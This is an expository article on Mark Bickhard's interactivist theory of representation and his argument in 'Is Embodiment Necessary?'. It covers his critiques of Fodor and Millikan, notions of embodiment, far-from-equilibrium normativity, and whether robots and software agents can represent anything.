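# Mark Bickhard's question "Is embodiment necessary?" and interactivist robotics

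## Mark Bickhard and the question he asked

Mark Bickhard is a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University who has worked since the early 1970s on a single theory of the mind, interactivism. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether thinking requires a body. In his 2008 chapter "Is Embodiment Necessary?", Bickhard uses interactivism to argue that it does. In his view, to think about the world, a system must be able to act on it and to be wrong about what will happen when it does. Some roboticists have tried to build machines on that principle. People who work with the theory meet at a series of Summer Institutes.

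### Career

Bickhard's *Vita* (2016) lists three degrees from the University of Chicago: a bachelor's in mathematics (1966), a master's in statistics (1970) and a doctorate in human development (1973). During his doctoral years he also trained as a clinician at the university's counselling centre, and he had a private psychotherapy practice from 1975 to 1990. His theory reflects this mixed background. It began in the mathematics of abstract machines, and he meant it from the start as an account of how people develop.

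Bickhard taught educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin for eighteen years. In Lehigh University's *Biographical Statement*, he recalls being refused tenure there three times before getting it on the fourth try. In 1990 he moved to Lehigh as Henry R. Luce Professor in Cognitive Robotics and the Philosophy of Knowledge. On *Mark Bickhard's Home Page*, he credits the post to Donald Campbell and Norman Melchert and disclaims responsibility for "the fancy title". Cognitive robotics is the attempt to build robots that perceive, learn and decide, while philosophers of knowledge ask how anything can know anything. Bickhard treats these as one problem, since an account of how knowing arises from things that do not know should also help an engineer build a machine that knows.

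Campbell, a psychologist, was a founder of the chair and an intellectual source for Bickhard. He argued that knowledge grows much as species evolve, by variation and selection, a position called evolutionary epistemology. Bickhard reaches the same position by his own argument in *Interactivism*, a short introduction to his theory. If the world cannot stamp knowledge into a passive mind, as a signet ring stamps wax, then the mind has to construct candidates, try them out and drop the ones that fail.

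### Representation and encodingism

A representation is a state or process that is about something and can be true or false of it. A belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the fridge, and is false if the fridge is empty. A footprint is caused by a foot but can't be true or false of it. Philosophers use the word normativity for this capacity to be true or false, or to succeed or fail. The hard part of explaining representation is to say how a physical thing, such as a brain or a computer, comes to have states that can be wrong.

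Researchers in symbolic artificial intelligence, which dominated the field for its first decades, took a representation to be a symbol, an item that a program stores and manipulates by rules. A symbol stood for a cow because some relation of "designation" tied it to cows, but Bickhard complains that they usually left that relation unspecified. The rules lead from symbols to other symbols, and it remains unclear what makes any of them a symbol of cows. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard calls this the "empty symbol problem": cognitive scientists rely on symbols but cannot supply their content, which is whatever a representation conveys about its object.

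Connectionists, who work with artificial neural networks, replaced the symbol with a pattern of activity. A network consists of many simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them until cows reliably evoke one pattern and horses another. The first pattern was supposed to represent the cow. Bickhard grants that the ability to train such systems and to spread information across many units is an important strength, but he sees no progress on representation. The network has acquired a reliable response to a class of inputs, which is not yet a claim about cows that could be true or false.

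He thinks both schools assume that representation is at bottom a correspondence between inner states and outer things, a view he calls encodingism. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2008), a long article that appeared about two weeks before the handbook, explains his objection with the example of Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter "s", which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. But the code exists only for people who already know the dots, the letter and the rule that pairs them. An encoding changes the form of a representation, but the content has to come from somewhere else. Bickhard therefore doesn't object to codes themselves, but he denies that a mind could consist only of codes, since none of them would then have a source of content.

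"Encodingism" is Bickhard's own label, and few of the people he applies it to would accept it. It covers theories that disagree about whether the crucial correspondence is a causal link, a law of nature, a statistical dependence, or a similarity of structure. His argument depends in large part on whether one objection can refute them all.

### What interactivism puts in its place

Interactivism is Bickhard's theory that representation arises from a system's interaction with its environment, not from processing inputs alone. His standard example is a frog that could eat either of two flies, eat a worm, or jump into the water to escape a hawk whose shadow is passing overhead. The frog can do only one of these things at a time, so its nervous system has to keep track of what it could do now. It does this with indications. Each indication is a functional pointer to an interaction the frog could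 start and to the internal state that should result.

The indication is true if the frog flicks its tongue to the left and eats, and false if the tongue comes back with nothing. The frog can register the failure because it ends up in a different state from the one indicated. Bickhard considers such an indication the most primitive form of representation. Its content is that a certain flick leads to eating in this situation. Nothing in the frog has to resemble a fly, or correspond to one in a way that the frog must know about.

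In the notes to Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), the host summarizes the idea slightly differently, saying that an anticipated interaction is true if carrying it out helps the organism keep up the exchange with its surroundings on which its life depends. Bickhard does connect truth with survival, since he derives one kind of success from the other, but for him an indication's truth depends on whether the indicated result would occur. An indication can therefore be true even if acting on it harms the organism. For example, a frog that swallows a poisonous insect has obtained the indicated result, at least for the moment, but is worse off for it.

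Thinking about objects is much more complex than flicking a tongue, and to explain it Bickhard borrows from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build up their knowledge of the world by acting on it. A child can look at a toy block, turn it, chew it or drop it, and each of these possibilities can be reached from the others. For example, the child can turn the block to see its back. The cluster of possibilities also survives many changes. If the child puts the block in a box and leaves the room, the possibilities remain, because the child can come back and open the box, but burning the block would end them. For Bickhard, to represent the block is to have such a cluster of linked indications, one that stays together while other things change. He says that this is Piaget's model in interactivist terms, and that he would not endorse all of Piaget.

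Charles Sanders Peirce's influence on Bickhard is more general. Peirce founded pragmatism, the American school of philosophy that explains the meaning of an idea through its practical consequences. Bickhard places his theory in the pragmatist tradition, naming Peirce and John Dewey in particular, and acknowledges strong connections with the psychologist James Gibson and the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He regards his account of how anticipating an interaction yields something true or false as his own contribution.

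The earliest version was simpler than any of this. *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) reprints its core from Bickhard's 1973 dissertation. He started from the Moore machine, a mathematical abstraction with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and each state produces an output. In the textbook case, the machine's outputs don't affect its inputs, and it "recognises" a string of inputs if the string takes it from its starting state to one of its designated final states. Bickhard connected two of these machines so that the outputs of each served as the inputs of the other, and called one the system and the other its environment. The system then recognises a string of inputs that its own outputs have elicited from the environment.

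Suppose a machine pushes on doors and ends in state A if the door opens and in state B if it does not. Ending in A distinguishes unlocked doors from locked ones, so the machine has detected something, but it has also opened the door. Bickhard could therefore describe the same process as recognition or detection, if one looks at the machine's final state, or as the construction of a new situation, if one looks at the door.

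State A sorts doors but is not a claim about them, so nothing here can be true or false yet. Bickhard changed this in 1980, when he realised that a system could use the outcome of one interaction to indicate that another is possible. If ending in A leads the machine to indicate that it can now roll through the doorway, the indication may be mistaken, since there could be a step behind the door. In a 1983 book with D. M. Richie, Bickhard moved from abstract machines to the theory of dynamic systems, because abstract machines have an order of steps but no durations, and timing matters to real interaction. He later gave an account of how normativity could arise in the physical world.

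Bickhard wrote as early as 1973 that knowing is an intrinsic characteristic of any living system. Enactivism, a better-known theory that grew out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, starts from the same idea and is about as old, and readers sometimes take interactivism for a variety of it. Bickhard denies that interactivism came from enactivism. The deeper difference is that many enactivists want to do without internal representations altogether, while Bickhard wants to keep them but explain them differently.

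### The handbook and the chapter

"Is Embodiment Necessary?" appeared in August 2008 in *Handbook of Cognitive Science: An Embodied Approach* (Calvo and Gomila, 2008), edited by Paco Calvo of the University of Murcia and Toni Gomila of the University of the Balearic Islands. The handbook has twenty-three chapters in seven parts, which run from conceptual issues through robotics, perception, the brain and meaning to emotion and social life. One chapter is about CajunBot, a driverless vehicle in a 2005 desert race, and another discusses mathematics as the hardest case for an embodied theory. In December 2006, Bickhard had given the opening talk at a workshop on embodied cognition in Palma de Mallorca, where Gomila's university is. The book may well have grown out of that workshop, since the workshop's subtitle is nearly the same as that of the handbook's introduction.

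The contributors were writing against cognitivism, the view of thinking as the rule-governed manipulation of inner symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* entry, Gibson had already rejected nearly all of the information-processing model, and connectionists had later challenged its reliance on symbols while still allowing a role for computation. By 2008 the open question was how much of cognitivism to abandon. *Embodiment and Explanation* (2008), the chapter directly after Bickhard's, defends the conservative view that the new interest in bodies and action is fully continuous with computational and representational approaches. In its description of the handbook, by contrast, the publisher promises explanations that do not rely on classical notions of computation and representation.

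Bickhard agrees with the radicals that the classical notion of representation cannot be repaired, and with the conservatives that cognition requires some kind of representation. In his view, both defenders and critics of representation in the debates of the 1990s were thinking of encodings.

His chapter in the *Handbook of Cognitive Science* has four parts: "Critiques", "Interactive Representation", "What Kind of Embodiment?" and "Conclusion". If representation were a correspondence, a machine with no body could have it as easily as an animal, so Bickhard first has to show that the correspondence theories fail. He criticizes the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, then sets out his own theory, and comes to the body last. In his opening pages he promises only "a word or two" on the kind of embodiment involved.

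### A useful body and a necessary one

Bickhard begins the chapter by conceding that "every known instance of a genuine cognitive agent is embodied." He adds that embodiment greatly influences artificial agents and can greatly help them, citing the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier. He also notes that the word "embodiment" has several meanings. None of this, he says, settles the basic question: "Is there a sense of embodiment in which being embodied is necessary ..."

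Cognition may not require a body even if everything capable of it has one. Before there were computers, every chess player had a heartbeat, though chess doesn't require one. Similarly, cognition might always come with a body because evolution had nothing else to work with, or because a good body makes a problem easier. Engineers can measure how much a body helps by changing a robot's legs or sensors and comparing the results. Many such experiments could show that bodies are useful without showing that a mind without one is impossible. Bickhard is asking about that stronger claim. He wants to know whether embodiment is part of the nature of cognition or is, in his words, "an important but secondary consideration" in building cognitive agents.

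A survey of cases cannot settle whether genuine cognition requires a body, because people disagree about which cases are genuine. Someone who believes that a program on a server already thinks will not accept that every known cognitive agent has a body, while someone who denies that the program thinks has to explain what it lacks. Since the dispute depends on what cognition is, Bickhard argues from a theory of representation rather than from a list of examples.

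His answer is that embodiment is "in fact necessary". He argues in the *Handbook of Cognitive Science* that representation, properly understood, requires "genuine interaction between a cognitive agent and the world", and writes elsewhere that "only an embodied agent can interact with its environment". Because he also holds that cognition involves representation, he concludes that cognition requires a body. This conclusion covers every possible cognitive agent, natural or artificial, but it requires a body only in the sense that interaction does, which does not yet mean limbs, flesh or a human shape. Most cognitive scientists would accept that cognition involves representation, and whether interaction requires a body depends partly on what counts as a body. Bickhard disagrees with nearly everyone he criticises over the claim that representation depends on interaction.

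## Why Bickhard thinks representation requires interaction

Bickhard's argument starts from error and gets to the body in five steps:

1. Representations can be wrong.
2. Some systems detect their own errors, since they learn from them.
3. If representation were a correspondence between inner states and outer things, only an outside observer could detect the errors.
4. A system that anticipates the result of an interaction can find out for itself that the anticipation was false.
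5. Only an embodied agent can interact with its environment.

Bickhard concludes that anything capable of representation must be embodied. Hardly anyone denies that representations can be wrong, or that animals learn from their mistakes. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski even argue that learning from mistakes requires misrepresentation, and therefore that fallible rational agents must have real mental representations.

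Bickhard adds his own requirement that a theory of representation explain system-detectable error, which is error that the system itself can register without an outside observer. He gives the reason in *Robots and Representations*: "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

The five steps leave a gap, because even if anticipating an interaction makes error detectable and correspondence does not, some other arrangement might make it detectable too. Bickhard argues by elimination, so he needs to have considered all the serious alternatives.

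### What is wrong with correspondence

Suppose a pattern of activity in a frog's brain represents a fly because flies cause it. The representation is correct when a fly causes the pattern, since the correspondence holds. But if something else causes it, there is no correspondence, so a correspondence theory implies that there is no representation and therefore nothing that could be incorrect. To explain error, a correspondence theorist has to add something that separates the right causes from the wrong ones.

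In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard argues that the problem is more basic than error. Codes get their content from other representations, as Morse code does from letters, and this chain has to end somewhere. A code at the end of the chain could only stand for whatever it stands for, which gives it no content. A causal link cannot supply the content either, because every regularity in nature produces correspondences and very few of them are representations. A neuroscientist who can observe both a frog's brain and the light falling on its eye can match one with the other, but the frog cannot observe both, so the match gives it no content.

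Sceptics about knowledge have long made a similar point about people. To check a belief, a person would have to compare it with the world, but she reaches the world only through her perceptions and beliefs, so she ends up comparing beliefs with beliefs. Bickhard thinks the sceptics reason well but wrongly assume that representations are correspondences. If they were, nobody could check them. But people and animals do learn from their errors, so they must detect some of them. Bickhard concludes that representation must be something other than correspondence.

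On Bickhard's account, a system compares the state it indicated with the state it ended up in. The environment helps determine where the system ends up, so the result of the comparison depends on the world even though the system has no separate access to it.

Mirski's claim that radical scepticism is no longer a problem for anyone who accepts interactivism seems too strong. Someone in a perfect simulation would be in the same states as someone in a real room, and no check of this kind would distinguish the two. Bickhard's argument requires only the weaker claim that systems fallibly detect some of their errors.

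### Fodor and the horse in the dark

Suppose a woman sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow". Cows usually cause her "cow" thoughts, but on dark nights horses cause them too. If the thought meant "cow, or horse on a dark night", she would have made no mistake. Fodor has to explain why it means only "cow".

Fodor answers that horses evoke the thought "cow" only by looking like cows, so they would not evoke it if cows did not, but cows would still evoke it if horses never did. He calls this asymmetric dependence and uses it to classify the thought that the horse evokes as an error.

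Bickhard replies with an example from biochemistry. A neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, binds to a receptor and sets off activity inside the cell. A poison with a similar shape binds to the same receptor and has the same effect. The poison works only because the receptor responds to the neurotransmitter, which would work just as well if the poison did not exist. This case fits Fodor's condition exactly, but the receptor does not misrepresent the poison as a neurotransmitter. Bickhard sees a biological function here but no representation.

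Fodor could exclude the receptor by limiting his condition to states that already take part in thinking, such as those that combine with other states in inferences. But asymmetric dependence would then explain only what a representation is about, not what makes something a representation.

Bickhard's other objection is that the woman cannot detect her error by Fodor's criterion, because she would have to know which causes depend on which. Fodor's best reply is that he set out to explain what makes her thought false, not how she finds out. She can find out by walking closer and seeing a horse, without knowing how the causes depend on each other. This is a good reply, though the example gives Bickhard some support because she detects her error by interacting with the world.

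### Millikan and the frog's ancestors

Millikan explains error as a failure of biological function, and she explains function by evolutionary history. A heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping. Similarly, the function of a frog's detector is to respond to food because earlier detectors did so. If it responds to a BB, a small metal pellet, it fails at its function, as a heart does when it stops pumping.

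In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, Bickhard objects that the frog knows nothing about the evolution of its detectors. It cannot compare what set them off with what should have set them off, so only a biologist who knows the history could identify an error. He also objects that this history makes no difference to what the frog does now. If an exact duplicate of the frog formed by accident, it would catch flies equally well, but on Millikan's theory its detectors would have no function and represent nothing.

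Millikan accepts this consequence, and her defenders can point out that other ordinary distinctions depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. Her theory also has the advantage of fitting the common view that the frog mistook the pellet for food. Bickhard has to treat the pellet like the poisonous insect, as a case in which the indication may be true and the frog has failed in some other way.

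A follower of Millikan can add error detection to the theory. Bielecka and Miłkowski do so in a 2020 chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* (abstract on PhilPeople). They keep biological function as the basis of truth and falsity, and argue that a system can detect error by checking whether its representations cohere. An animal that sees a fly and then tastes metal has evidence of a mistake, even if it knows nothing about its ancestors. Bickhard could answer that a clash between two codes is no use to a system for which neither has content, but that is his general objection to encodingism, not a separate problem about detecting error.

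### How a pointer can be wrong

Bickhard faults other accounts for building representation out of parts that already represent, so his own account can't do the same. He uses pointers instead. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that a program can follow to a routine or a place in memory. Two pointers, one to a routine and one to the expected internal state, can form an indication, provided the system can check whether it has reached that state.

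Suppose a wheeled robot has a contact sensor on its front bumper. One bit in its memory is 1 when the sensor is clear and 0 when something is pressing on it. The robot also has a shove routine that drives it forward hard for half a second and then brakes. When it shoves a loose box, the box slides a little farther after the robot stops, so the sensor clears.

Now the robot reaches a new box, which is bolted to the floor. When its sensor registers contact, the program sets up one pointer to the shove routine and another to the memory location that should hold a 1 afterwards. The robot shoves, but the box doesn't move and the sensor stays pressed. The program checks that location, finds a 0, and registers the failure.

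The program contains no symbol for a box, a bolt or the property of being movable. But by setting up those pointers, the robot implicitly treats the thing in front of it as something that will clear the sensor when shoved. Bickhard calls this an implicit predication, meaning that the robot attributes a property to its environment without stating it. This attribution is the content of the representation. It is true if the box is loose and false if it is bolted down. In this case it was already false before the robot shoved the box and found out, because the indicated result would not have occurred.

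The expected result must be a state of the robot, because if the second pointer were supposed to pick out the fact that the box has moved, the robot would first have to represent that fact, and Bickhard would be assuming what he wants to explain. But this makes the check not very specific. If the sensor had jammed, the robot would have found the same 0 after shoving a loose box. It can detect that something has gone wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the box or the bumper.

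The robot can respond to the failure by trying again or choosing another routine. If it can learn, it can also change the conditions under which it expects a shove to work. It might discover that boxes that give slightly when nudged nearly always slide when shoved. Nudging then sorts boxes into two kinds, and the robot sets up the indication for shoving only after a box has given way. Bickhard thinks an interactive system can also use the distinctions drawn by sensors and neural networks to decide which indications to set up, without treating those distinctions as descriptions of what is out there.

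### The toy block

Bickhard uses the example of a child's toy block to answer the objection that his theory covers only actions such as shoving and tongue-flicking, while thoughts are usually about objects. To get from "this will clear my sensor if I shove it" to "this is a box", he relies on how indications depend on one another.

A system can indicate that interaction A will lead to outcome Q, and that interaction B will then become possible and lead to outcome R. Many such links form a web, and the child's cluster of possible interactions with the block is a part of that web that stays intact through most of what happens to the block.

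In Bickhard's view, an infant's block is nothing more than this. Substance and molecules come later, when people develop theories about blocks.

This shows that interaction can represent simple objects. Bickhard offers it as a sketch and leaves numbers and other abstractions to other works. An adult's belief that a certain star has burnt out is even harder to explain this way, because the adult can't do anything to the star that resembles turning over a block.

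### Must the system be able to detect the error?

Bickhard holds that something is a representation for a system only if it can be true or false for that system. The fact that animals learn from error supports a weaker claim, that a theory of representation must allow for error detection. It doesn't show that something must be detectable as false to be a representation.

*Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology* gives the example of someone who sits at a bus stop that buses no longer serve. She is wrong from the moment she sits down, whether or not she ever realises it. Bickhard can accept this because he requires only that error be detectable, and she could detect hers when the bus she expects doesn't come.

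Other cases are harder to square with the requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors. A mouse that expects cheese and steps on a trap may die before it can detect its mistake. A man may wrongly believe that it rained on his garden on a certain day a thousand years ago, and nothing he could do would reveal the error. Bickhard would do better to apply the requirement to systems than to single representations. A system would have to be able to detect some of its errors, and its more remote beliefs would have to be built out of indications that it could test. This amendment seems reasonable, but it gives up the idea that each representation can be checked individually.

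Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe a system that would fail even the amended requirement. It has no senses, but it copes with a changing environment because a process inside it unfolds in a way that resembles the changes outside. A greenhouse would work this way if a clockwork model of the sun's path opened and closed its vents. If the clockwork ran slow, the model would misrepresent the sun's position and the plants would suffer, but nothing in the greenhouse could detect the error.

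The clockwork's resemblance to the sun explains why the vents open at the right time, and would still explain this if all the people went away. This counts against Bickhard's possible reply that the clockwork represents the sun only for its builders. Bickhard has identified an important class of representations, those that a system can correct for itself, but he has not shown that there are no others.

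### A machine that only watches

A camera fixed above a road might feed video to a program that predicts each frame from the earlier ones. The program compares its prediction with the frame that arrives and adjusts itself if they differ, but it never moves the camera or affects the traffic. When a lorry brakes unexpectedly, the prediction is false and the program detects the mismatch without help from an observer. The prediction even has implicit content of Bickhard's kind, since it presupposes a road that will produce a certain frame next. This seems to be system-detectable error without interaction. If so, a system could meet Bickhard's central demand without acting on anything.

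Bickhard has compared his theory with predictive-brain theories, according to which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and revises its models to reduce the discrepancy. He objects to calling this discrepancy an "error". Two signals differ, and the system settles into a state where they differ less. That is a fact about the system's dynamics, and the difference is a mistake only if the system has failed to meet some standard. He thinks these theories provide no such standard apart from assumptions taken to be built in from the start.

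Rick Grush proposed that the brain contains emulators, inner models of the body and its surroundings that predict the feedback from a movement. In *Representation*, Stojanov and Bickhard (2004) raise a similar issue when they ask how an emulator could have the normativity that representation requires.

Both theories describe active systems. Grush's emulators work alongside movement, and Andy Clark, in the blog post *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, insists that predictive brains do not passively await stimulation. Bickhard's complaint about the missing standard would apply however active the systems were.

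This point also applies to the robot with the box, which is a problem for Bickhard. The robot's check comes down to a difference between two values, a 1 and a 0. He can say that the robot uses the difference to decide what to do next, but the camera's program uses its own difference to improve its forecasts. Neither use explains why a mismatch should count as a failure for the system. To explain that, Bickhard appeals to the way living things keep themselves in existence, which neither the robot nor the camera does.

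Another of Bickhard's replies concerns choice. According to a 2025 review of his book *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, he thinks representation emerges when living beings can relate to alternative possibilities of interaction. A robot that could shove the box, go round it or back away can choose which possibility to test, whereas the camera can only wait for a single outcome. The robot can represent what would happen if it shoved the box even when nobody is shoving it.

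This is a real advantage, and it may be the best reason to think that passive prediction could never yield anything like the child's grasp of a block. But it supports only the claim that an interactive system can represent more than a passive one, not that a passive one represents nothing. System-detectable error does not establish that representation requires interaction unless Bickhard can rule out the camera on other grounds.

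### Bringing correspondence back

Some of Bickhard's more sympathetic critics think he was right about action but rejected too much along with encodingism. In *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, Gładziejewski (2015) discusses a family of theories, including Bickhard's, that require a representation to help guide a system's actions. He argues that some structures meet this condition without doing anything that could usefully be described as representing.

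A gas boiler illustrates the worry. Its controller opens the valve, makes a spark, waits a few seconds, and closes the valve if the sensor detects no flame. The boiler has a routine, an expected internal state and a check, so on the pointer model it represents its burner as ready to light. Bickhard could accept that or require more than pointers. Gładziejewski adds a second requirement, a suitable relation between the inner structure and the thing it represents.

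Miłkowski develops a similar idea as an amendment to interactivism. In the abstract of *Interactivism mechanized* (2025), he keeps Bickhard's view that representation emerges from interaction, his rejection of encodingism, and his emphasis on error that the system itself can detect. He adds computation, a "non-encodingist correspondence", and mechanistic explanation, which explains what a system does by its organised parts and their activities.

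A non-encodingist correspondence need not be a contradiction in Bickhard's vocabulary. He denies that correspondence makes something a representation, but he could still allow that a robot's inner map matches the room, and that the match explains why so many of the robot's indications turn out to be true. The robot would discover mistakes in the map by driving around and bumping into things, though a ceiling camera might also reveal some of them.

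## What kind of body the argument requires

If cognition requires a body only because it requires interaction, the kind of body depends on what interaction requires. Bickhard gives two conditions in texts from before and after the handbook chapter. In *Robots and Representations*, from the late 1990s, he requires a closed loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs through the environment. In a 2015 interview and in *Inter- and En- activism*, he also requires that success and failure matter to the system itself. He thinks they can matter only to something that would cease to exist if it stopped exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings. Some computer programs meet the first condition, but Bickhard thinks no computer or present-day robot meets the second.

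### Six notions of embodiment

Cognitive scientists who agree that the mind is embodied often mean different things by it. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), Ziemke distinguishes six notions:

- **Structural coupling:** the system and its environment can each change the other's state.
- **Historical embodiment:** the system's present form results from a history of such coupling.
- **Physical embodiment:** the system has a physical body.
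- **Organismoid embodiment:** the body resembles an organism's in its form, senses or movements.
- **Organismic embodiment:** the body is alive.
- **Social embodiment:** the body plays a part in dealings with others.

Structural coupling is too weak a requirement for Bickhard's purposes. Ziemke repeats an example from Quick and colleagues, a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra. The wind acts on the rock, and the rock alters the flow of air. The outcrop arguably has a closed loop, since erosion changes its shape and therefore the wind that reaches it. But the loop matters only in a system that anticipates what will come back to it. The outcrop sets up no such indications, so nothing about it can be true or false.

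Bickhard's argument doesn't require historical embodiment either, for the reason he gave against Millikan. An accidental duplicate of a frog would have the kind of body the argument requires.

Ziemke's example of organismoid embodiment is a small wheeled robot with two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing needed to respond to certain sound frequencies. Bickhard set aside this kind of usefulness at the start of his chapter. On his theory, though, the shape of a body should affect what a system can represent. A robot without a gripper cannot indicate that it could turn a block over, so its representation of the block would consist of fewer possibilities than a child's. It could still represent something, as a frog does with no hands and little social life.

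Whether the body must be physical depends on which of Bickhard's conditions applies. In his 1973 model, the system and its environment were both abstract machines, so a closed loop doesn't require a physical body. Ziemke reports that Stan Franklin, a computer scientist, likewise counted software agents as embodied if they were coupled to their surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks instead required sensors and motors. Ziemke doesn't treat this as a separate notion of embodiment because a sensor is hard to distinguish from any other channel through which the world affects a system. Bickhard's second condition does require a physical body, and it comes close to requiring a living one.

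### The candle and the bacterium

Bickhard uses thermodynamics to explain how a mismatch can be a failure for a system. He says physics contains many differences, but few whose two sides are unequal in the way success and failure are.

Bickhard bases normativity on the difference between things that need upkeep to persist and things that don't. An isolated rock settles into thermodynamic equilibrium and can stay there for billions of years, but a candle flame in a sealed jar uses up its oxygen and goes out. Bickhard describes processes like the flame as far from equilibrium, meaning that they cease to exist when their exchange with their surroundings stops. Whatever helps keep the flame going serves a function for it.

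Some processes need outside help to stay far from equilibrium. Pumps, for example, can keep a vat of chemicals in that state by constantly feeding it. A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs. Its heat keeps the temperature above the point of combustion and vaporises the wax, and the air current it creates brings in oxygen and carries off waste. The flame is therefore self-maintaining, but it has only one way of maintaining itself, so it can't do anything different when the wax runs out.

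A bacterium can switch between activities as conditions change. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it becomes more concentrated. If the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles, and sets off again. It has to switch because swimming towards food helps it, while swimming away from food harms it. Bickhard calls such a system recursively self-maintenant, because it maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

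To account for truth and falsity, Bickhard adds that a system that could do several things needs to select one that is available. In his example, you can't open the fridge for a beer if you are in the middle of a forest. Indications of what is possible therefore serve a function, and they can be wrong. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, argue in the same order, grounding representation in the normativity of far-from-equilibrium systems.

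This gives Bickhard a standard that the box-shoving robot lacked, but a weak one. A forest fire also keeps itself going, yet it is odd to think that something has gone wrong for the fire when rain puts it out. If "failure" means only that a process has stopped, Bickhard has explained less than he wanted to. Salmon raise a different problem, because many die soon after spawning. Spawning does nothing to keep the individual fish alive, yet a salmon that cannot spawn seems to have failed at something. Bickhard could count the lineage as the process that persists, but this would bring him closer to Millikan.

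The second condition also rules out the camera above the road, since its program doesn't maintain itself and its bad forecasts are not failures for it. Anything that maintains itself has to draw on its surroundings, and so has to interact with them. But this doesn't show that each of its representations anticipates an interaction. A paralysed patient may expect a nurse to come through the door at six. The patient is alive and the visit matters to her, but her expectation is not about the result of anything she could do. Bickhard could reply that she built up her understanding of doors and nurses through earlier interactions, but that is a claim about how people develop and would need its own evidence.

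### Do present-day robots represent anything?

In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard says that "moderately complex robots" naturally have a form of representation for themselves, not just for an observer or designer. He thinks engineers will produce it whether or not they recognise it, because in general a robot can choose between actions only by their anticipated results. The robot compares the indicated results with its current "set-points", target values like the temperature set on a thermostat. Bickhard doesn't discuss where the set-points come from in the paper, but in a robot an engineer usually supplies them.

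He sounds very different in the interview *Dr. Mark Bickhard* (Faggella, 2015). "I don't think computers could ever have normativity," he says, adding that robots "as we currently conceive them" aren't far from equilibrium. A robot moves closer to equilibrium as its battery runs down, but it doesn't cease to exist when it gets there, because each of its parts, like a rock, persists at equilibrium.

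Faggella's interview mixes quotation with paraphrase and is inconsistent about future robots. In one passage Bickhard seems to rule out self-maintaining robots for good. In another he says people might one day build far-from-equilibrium systems, and future robots "might have a stake in the world". The second passage is probably closer to his considered view. Hakli and Seibt, in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, summarise a 2017 chapter in which he argues that robots could be genuinely social if they were far from equilibrium and had the right architecture, but that contemporary robots are not.

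Bickhard had the thermodynamic condition available when he wrote *Robots and Representations*, but he didn't apply it there. In *Inter- and En- activism*, he lists far-from-equilibrium normativity among the additions to his original framework, but traces it to a paper from 1993, several years before *Robots and Representations*.

The two positions are compatible if "for the robot" has two senses. In a weak sense, an error exists for the robot if the robot's own processes register a mismatch and use it. In a strong sense, the mismatch must also be a failure from the robot's side, because the robot has something at stake. Present-day robots could have representation in the weak sense only. This reading preserves most of what Bickhard wrote, but it conflicts with his later view. He had argued that something is a representation for a system only if it can be true or false for that system, and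 he now holds that correctness is normative and that computers have no normativity. By this later standard, the robot with the box is organised like a representing system but represents nothing. The thermodynamic condition adds to his theory, but it amounts to a reversal of his position on robots.

Faggella also reports a suggestion that robots could begin to have a stake by maintaining what they have learned and what they have become through learning. This might be easier to build than an artificial metabolism. But a robot can save what it has learned to a disk, where it will persist without upkeep, much as a rock does. To resemble the bacterium, the robot would have to lose what it had learned unless its own activity maintained it.

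### Testing the two conditions

The table applies both conditions to six systems. "Inference" marks a verdict that follows from Bickhard's theory but does not appear in these texts.

| System | Closed loop? | Do success and failure matter to it? | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Watson | No | No | Bickhard |
| A chatbot that only answers | Only through its user | No | Loop: inference. Stake: Bickhard, on computers in general |
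| A software agent that acts and reads the results | Yes | No | Loop: inference. Stake: Bickhard, on computers in general |
| An agent in a simulated world | Yes | No | Inference |
| A battery-powered robot | Yes | No | Bickhard |
| A bacterium | Yes | Yes | Bickhard |

Watson, a question-answering system, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Bickhard told Faggella that Watson could not think because it doesn't interact and, "more fundamentally", because interactions have to be able to succeed or fail. The first reason is doubtful, since Watson chose some of the clues, and each choice affected what it had to answer next. The second would apply even if Watson had arms and legs.

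A chatbot that gives one answer and stops has no loop. In a longer conversation, its answers affect what the user types, so the user serves as its environment. Beaulieu and Kriegman suggest in *Glamour muscles* (2023) that language models would achieve a linguistic counterpart of physical embodiment if they directly helped determine how people use language. It is less clear that a chatbot sets up indications. A language model training on existing text predicts words that its outputs cannot affect, just as the camera predicts traffic it cannot affect. Training that scores the model's own answers comes closer to interaction.

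The loop is much clearer in a coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests and reads the results. If the agent changes a line because it expects a test to pass, and the test fails, it can register the failure and try another change. By Bickhard's standard of the late 1990s, this agent represents its environment at least as well as a robot that pushes boxes. By his later standard it doesn't, because nothing happens to the agent if the tests keep failing. Beaulieu and Kriegman make the same point about energy. Supplying a computer with electricity only when it did something useful would not train it, because nothing in its organisation makes it act to obtain energy.

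An agent in a simulated world can have a loop too, as Bickhard's pair of abstract machines did. Suppose a programmer gives a simulated bacterium an energy score that falls when it moves and rises when it finds simulated sugar, and the program deletes the bacterium when the score reaches zero. The simulated bacterium appears to have something to lose, but the computer stores a zero as easily as any other number. The program deletes the bacterium only because the programmer wrote a rule for it, whereas a real bacterium that runs out of food dies without such a rule.

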